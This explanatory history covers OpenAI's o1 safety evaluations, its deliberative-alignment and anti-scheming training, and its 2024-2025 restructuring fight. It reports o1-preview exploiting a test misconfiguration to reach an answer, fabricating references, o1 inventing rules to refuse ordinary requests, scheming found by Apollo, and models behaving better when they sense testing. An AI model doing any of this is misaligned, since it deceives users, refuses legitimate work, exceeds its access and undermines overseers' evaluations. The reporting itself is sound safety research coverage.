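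In September OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium risk for CBRN and persuasion and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. In December o1 got the same ratings. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model. OpenAI gave the models that rating for CBRN because it found that they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that they could not enable a novice to reproduce one, because the work takes hands-on laboratory skill.

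The low cybersecurity rating came from tests on hacking-competition problems, where o1-preview solved few above high-school level. In one attempt, the target system had failed to start because of a bug, and o1-preview exploited a misconfiguration in the test equipment to get the answer anyway. OpenAI called this benign but said it showed key elements of power seeking, since the model had gained access to more of the system when its task proved impossible.

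Outside testers had little time to assess o1-preview before its release. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, received the model on 3 September and stopped testing on the 9th, three days before the release. It found o1-preview no better at autonomous tasks than the best model then available to the public, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But METR would not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because small changes to the test software had raised its performance substantially.

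### Looking for deception

OpenAI also tested the monitoring that it had given as a reason for hiding the chain of thought. It prompted GPT-4o to read o1-preview's reasoning and answers and flag cases where o1-preview knowingly gave users false information or left out something crucial. GPT-4o flagged 811 of 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts, or 0.79%. In 389 of those, the reasoning contained evidence that the answer was made up. Typically the prompt asked for references, and o1-preview, which could not search the internet, produced plausible titles and links. In OpenAI's example, a request for brownie recipes, o1-preview wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should "format plausible ones".

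The December card reports 180 flags out of the same total number of responses, or 0.17%. In half of those cases, o1 invented a policy, such as a ban on helping with university applications, and withheld an answer because of it. OpenAI found no case in either round of a model deceiving a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

These rates are best read as a measure of what a simple monitor could catch. OpenAI had checked the monitor on a small set of examples and found it 92% accurate. At that accuracy, it would have made about 8,200 mistakes across 102,443 responses, ten times the number of flags in September. It must therefore either have missed a lot of deception or performed much better on ordinary prompts than on the examples, and OpenAI did not publish enough to tell which. The method also depends on the chain of thought reflecting how the model arrives at its answer,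 which the company called an open research question.

Apollo designed its tests to provoke misconduct, and o1 proved capable of basic scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. However, Apollo thought this was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

### The American and British evaluation

The US AI Safety Institute tested o1 under a memorandum it had signed with OpenAI at the end of August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give OpenAI feedback on safety. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandum was not legally binding.

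The two institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release on 5 December and published them on 18 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compares o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the US institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. The best of the other models solved 35%. In the UK institute's tests, o1 did worse than the best of the other models, scoring 36% against 46% on beginner-level cybersecurity tasks and 50% against 67% on software engineering. The institutes judged o1 roughly equal to existing models except in cryptography.

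That result was reassuring only for the version the institutes had received, which had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The institutes worked around these faults, warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and made no claims about other versions of o1. The British institute did not publish its biological findings.

This kind of testing continued after the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI later said that its voluntary work with the American and British bodies had led to practical security improvements, such as better safeguards against biological misuse.

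### Which version OpenAI tested

When the December card came out, readers noticed that o1 scored below o1-preview on several tests of dangerous capabilities. On college-level hacking problems, for instance, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview 25%. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, Roon, explained on social media that the company had run those tests on an earlier version that did not follow instructions as well. Roon wrote that the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

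This did not reassure the blogger Zvi, who argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that if the tests were meant to check for dangerous abilities before a release, it was alarming that the released model was stronger than the one OpenAI had tested. Zvi also complained that the card gave no separate results for o1 pro, a mode that used more compute and launched the same day. Zvi asked OpenAI for comment on 11 December and had received no substantive answer two days later.

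The original card disclosed the problem only in a single sentence, which called the model in the Preparedness tests "near-final". On 19 December OpenAI (2024) added a fuller explanation to the online version. The company had tested refusals, jailbreaks and chains of thought on the model released on 5 December, but the Preparedness tests and the external red teaming had used the near-final version. OpenAI said that the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, that they did not alter the underlying base model, and that the earlier results therefore still applied. In a footnote, the company added that the card did not cover an improved o1 released on 17 December.

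Zvi's title overstated the case, since much of the card was about the released o1. The criticism still holds for the tests that decided whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI's defence is reasonable for biology, because better formatting does not give a model new scientific knowledge. It is less convincing for hacking and autonomy, where a model can fail a task because it misuses a tool. METR, which also tested an earlier version, estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious in this way. Even with those failures, it found o1 comparable to people given two hours per task. A small improvement in following instructions could have raised those scores considerably. This does not show that o1 deserved a high rating, but OpenAI had less evidence against one than the card first implied.

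### Deliberative alignment

On 20 December OpenAI published the method it had used to make the o1 models follow its safety rules. Earlier methods used such rules to judge a model's answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the judgments. Deliberative alignment teaches it the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the process, which starts from a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data:

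1. OpenAI gives this model prompts sorted by safety category, together with the rules for that category. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
2. A judge model that can also see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model now has to produce the relevant rules from memory.
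4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the same judge rewards answers that comply.

People write the rules but don't have to write or label example answers. In OpenAI's illustration, a user encodes a request for help in avoiding the police and asks for a reply that leaves out the decoded text. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recognises the trick, applies the rule against helping with wrongdoing and refuses.

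A developer can make any model safer by having it refuse more often, so deliberative alignment has to be judged on harmless requests as well. OpenAI's September tests covered both harmful and harmless requests. StrongREJECT measures safety against the most effective tenth of a set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-4o scored 0.22 out of 1 and o1-preview scored 0.84. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). GPT-4o answered 92.4% of them and o1-preview answered 97.6%. The full o1 answered 94%, a smaller gain over GPT-4o. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because the o1 models also differed from GPT-4o in the rest of their training.

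The o1 models did less well against attacks that adapted to their responses. In September, automated tools kept rewording requests that the models had refused, and o1-preview resisted these attempts only 44% of the time. In a public contest before the December release, 6% of attempts to extract harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once an attacker had got past its refusals.

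Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* warns that a model might learn to write good reasoning about rules without being guided by it. It compares the chain of thought to the reflections that a history teacher made pupils write about their homework. Because the teacher graded the reflections, the pupils described the diligent research they were supposed to have done. OpenAI tried to limit this danger by grading chains of thought only when selecting fine-tuning examples, and not during reinforcement learning. Even so, the method is in tension with the company's statement in September that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, since the fine-tuning examples do teach the model to cite policy there.

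Later research suggests that the training can leave earlier unsafe behavior in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, which internally resembled the original model, before this training, more closely than the safe answers did. When the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and chose the one least like the original model, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. They did not test OpenAI's models, which learn from examples they generate themselves rather than from a stronger model's.

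In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo adapted the method to reduce scheming. They wrote a short set of principles, the first of which banned covert actions and strategic deception, and trained versions of two later reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before acting. This time Apollo had limited access to the raw chains of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Across more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

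The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The training had also made the models more likely to recognise when they were being tested. When the researchers removed this recognition from a model's reasoning, covert behaviour increased. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore have occurred because the models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, which would help explain the smaller improvement on realistic conversations.

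### Twelve days of releases and o3

OpenAI held "12 days" of announcements, one each weekday from 5 to 20 December. On the first day it presented the full o1 and a $200-a-month subscription that included o1 pro. Sora followed on the third day. On the last day, OpenAI previewed o3, which it released in April 2025, and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access.

The o3 preview scored far higher than GPT-4o on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver works out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. At the same price for compute, the higher score would have cost roughly $3,400 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained the model on part of the test's public practice set, as the rules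 allowed. The company released a different version of o3 in April, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. The same day, Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it, which many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but it had reported its own score on a test whose contents it had largely seen. Epoch later measured about 10% for the released o3, although both the model and the set of problems had changed.

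All these scores are now out of date. When o1 launched, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted on the reference page *o1* (2024), suggested that people might pay far higher computing costs for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

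Altman had made a broader forecast on 23 September 2024, eleven days after the release of o1-preview, in an essay called "The Intelligence Age". He wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and three thousand would be December 2032. He based the forecast on the steady improvement of deep learning as developers gave it more resources, and warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become scarce and mostly for the rich. OpenAI was then trying to raise billions of dollars to pay for its own chips and energy.

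## September to December: executives leave and OpenAI plans to become a for-profit

On 25 September 2024, two weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, Mira Murati announced that she was leaving the company. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, did the same within hours. That day Reuters reported that OpenAI was planning to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. By the end of the year the company had published its plan and was defending it against former employees, Meta and Elon Musk, while two state attorneys general reviewed it.

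### What the departing staff said

John Schulman, the co-founder who took over alignment research after Leike resigned, had left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. Murati said she wanted time and space for her own exploration. McGrew wanted a break, and Zoph called his exit a personal career decision. Altman said the three who left in September had decided independently.

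None of the four publicly gave safety or the planned restructuring as a reason for leaving. Murati later testified that her problems with Altman continued after his return, which suggests another motive, but she did not give it when she left. Schulman's move to Anthropic is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety work, because he left Anthropic after about six months. He and Zoph both joined Thinking Machines Lab, the company Murati founded.

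Miles Brundage announced on 23 October that he was leaving OpenAI after six years. He led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, publish more freely and be more independent. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, as Quartz reported. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he said that whether they were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

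Brundage left on good terms and called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. But OpenAI disbanded his team, which assessed the company's readiness, just as he was saying that the company was not ready. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined other teams.

Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage, left about five weeks later. She told colleagues that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her and that she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside. In May 2026 she testified for Musk. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said the company had moved from research towards products, and the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI had offered her team the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none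 that would let her continue her work.

During Campbell's cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked her whether developing AI required enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She conceded that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That is defensible if the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, since policy research serves that goal and doesn't require a data centre. Since 2019, however, OpenAI had pursued the mission mainly by trying to build AGI itself, which was getting more expensive every year.

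### The October funding

On 2 October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $157 billion. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* says OpenAI had less than two years to free its business from the nonprofit's control, or the $6.6 billion would turn into debt. OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year, would then have to repay the investors.

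OpenAI said that investors wanted conventional shares. Professor Dorff, a corporate-law specialist at UCLA, told Engadget that he found it hard to believe a cap on returns of 100 times their investment had deterred them. At a valuation of $157 billion, a new investor could reach that cap only if OpenAI became worth more than $15 trillion. OpenAI had also reportedly agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years. But it had said in 2019 that later investors would get lower caps than the first ones, and it never published the figures. The caps may therefore have deterred investors more than Dorff's example implies.

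### Microsoft and the competition authorities

Microsoft had given up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July, about eight months after getting it. Microsoft said the new board had made good progress and no longer needed an observer. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were also examining the partnership, which gave Microsoft a legal reason to distance itself from OpenAI.

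Regulators in the EU, Britain and the US examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but none decided whether it was good for competition. The European Commission had already concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply, but it kept asking about exclusive terms between the companies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and two similar partnerships between cloud companies and Anthropic. The report warned that such deals could lock AI developers into one supplier and give the larger partner sensitive information, but it did not accuse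 anyone of breaking the law.

### The plan of 27 December

OpenAI (2024) set out the new structure two days after Christmas. It had three main provisions:

- **The business.** The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business".
- **The nonprofit's stake.** The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers.
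- **The nonprofit's work.** It would hire its own leaders and staff and run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI did not mention the profit caps, but ordinary shares have none. The table compares the plan with the arrangement it would have replaced.

| | Structure since 2019 | Plan of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board; the nonprofit has only a shareholder's votes |
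| Who gets profit above the cap | The nonprofit | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
| What directors must weigh | The mission, ahead of profit | Shareholders' returns, the people the company affects, and the mission |

Under the plan, an early investor whose $10 million stake paid $3 billion would keep all of it, including the $2 billion that the cap would have sent to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would gain only through its own shares, so its gain would depend on how many it got. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, cites a January 2025 press report that put the proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of the company at the October valuation, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation that OpenAI was then reportedly seeking.

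### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI defended its for-profit plan by citing its funding history. As a laboratory, it had raised computing credits and $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of the cash from Musk. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2024 its competitors were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it had to raise more than it had imagined, and that investors would not provide that much without ordinary equity.

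It also claimed that the old structure served the nonprofit badly, because the board could not directly consider the interests of the people who paid for the mission and the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business. It said that shares in a successful company would make the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in history and multiply what its donors had given. It added that a PBC was a familiar legal form with a built-in duty to the public, and that other AI companies already used it.

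OpenAI had a strong case for raising more capital, since nobody expected donors to pay for data centres. But this was a much better reason to issue ordinary shares than to end the nonprofit's control. A company can sell investors an uncapped share of its profits while someone else appoints its directors. Founders with special voting shares often have this power.

### The objections

Brundage saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI had not explained who would have which voting rights, and he feared that a rich charity on the side would leave the PBC free to become a normal company. He argued that decisions on pricing and safety also had to serve the original mission. Leike objected that OpenAI was replacing that mission with much less ambitious charity work. He wanted the nonprofit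 to pay for AI governance, alignment research and help for workers displaced by AI. OpenAI gave the nonprofit some of this work when it completed its restructuring ten months later.

Dorff made the same objection on legal grounds, arguing that a charity's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose and that the nonprofit would be handing over its control of the business and its right to the profits from AGI. He doubted that any sum could replace that control, because the nonprofit needed it to do its job. Another law professor told Engadget that a PBC's duties would not make up for the loss, because directors can defend almost any decision as serving a public benefit as broad as OpenAI's.

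Encode, an advocacy group that had supported California's SB 1047, filed a brief on 27 December backing Musk's attempt to stop the conversion in court. It argued that OpenAI would replace a legal duty to put safety and the public first with a duty to balance them against shareholders' returns. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its lawyer Nathan Calvin for information about the group's funding and any connection with Musk. Kwon said the company had good reason to ask who was behind its critics. Encode denied that Musk funded it, and its argument about OpenAI's legal duty did not depend on who its funders were.

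Meta had written to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, earlier in December, asking him to block the conversion. It warned that startups would copy OpenAI by raising tax-deductible donations as charities and becoming for-profit companies once their technology worked. Taylor, OpenAI's chair, replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake. Meta competes with OpenAI and stood to gain if its rival ran short of money, but its point about the incentive for other founders is sound.

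The attorneys general mattered most, because they could go to court on the public's behalf. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before OpenAI published the plan. She wanted OpenAI to put its safety mission before profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and give the nonprofit a fair deal in money and access to technology. The December plan didn't meet the first two demands, so OpenAI had to negotiate with her office and Bonta's.

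### Musk's lawsuits

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken an agreement to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit. OpenAI published old emails in which Musk had accepted the need for a for-profit and suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. He dropped the case in June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a broader lawsuit in federal court on 5 August. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to halt the conversion.

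The judge refused Musk's request in March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered an early trial. In February, Musk and other investors had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI's board rejected. The bid was more than three times the reported $30 billion value of the stake that OpenAI had planned to give the nonprofit, which made that value harder to defend as a fair price.

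At trial in 2026 Musk pursued two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He said Altman and Brockman had taken the $38 million he donated and used it to build a business worth $800 billion. His lawyers confronted Brockman with an old journal entry in which Brockman had called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk. Altman and Brockman answered that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and sued only after starting a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers added that Musk's donations had no conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce.

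The jury never reached these arguments. Claims of breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years, so Musk could not sue in August 2024 over a breach he had known about, or should have known about, before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports his answer that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its profit caps. This argument was awkward because Altman was still describing OpenAI's structure as capped-profit in May 2025.

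On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers had to make the decision. She immediately adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had asked her to remove Altman and Brockman, unwind the for-profit and make the defendants return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

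OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit, but the jury had made no finding either way. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge thought he would have difficulty because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn factual findings that have substantial evidence behind them.

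### What became of the plan

OpenAI had abandoned the central part of the December plan a year before the verdict, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The business would still become a PBC and drop its profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors.

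At least one very large investor was willing to invest with the nonprofit still in control. Altman said that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). This undercuts the December argument for making the nonprofit give up control.

OpenAI completed the new structure on 28 October 2025, after Jennings issued a statement that she did not object and Bonta agreed not to oppose it in court. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI did not disclose how many.

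The attorneys general attached conditions. California Attorney General (2025) sets out the most important ones in a signed memorandum:

- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board.
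- The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year, and the Foundation gives Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the mission.

OpenAI had already given the committee the power to stop a release in September 2024. But it could no longer make material changes to that power without telling the attorney general, and it had accepted that a California court would settle disputes over the agreement.

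Not For Private Gain, whose signatories included Calvin of Encode, called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. The coalition regretted that the duty to consider only the mission did not clearly cover decisions such as lobbying, and so might not have governed OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. It also noted that other shareholders could remove up to a third of the PBC's directors a year by a two-thirds vote, and that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. This overlap left the Foundation's board little independence to oversee the company, though OpenAI had a year to move one more director to the Foundation alone.

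Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. An obvious counterexample is that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but his return within days supports Weissman's doubts about how much its formal power matters.

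The financial terms remain disputed too. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what part of its mission a nonprofit with a stake worth about $200 billion could not afford, Schizer replied that it could have had more. Jennings had hired her own financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the deal, which is some evidence that the terms were reasonable. But without knowing the old caps and the terms of the extra shares, outsiders cannot calculate whether 26% was a fair exchange.

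By the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.02% of its holdings, though it had received its shares only two months before the year ended. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for technical work to make society more resilient to AI, but has given no public timetable.

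In June 2026 OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidential papers for a stock market listing. It had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to pay for its grants, but each sale would reduce its stake in the company it is supposed to control.
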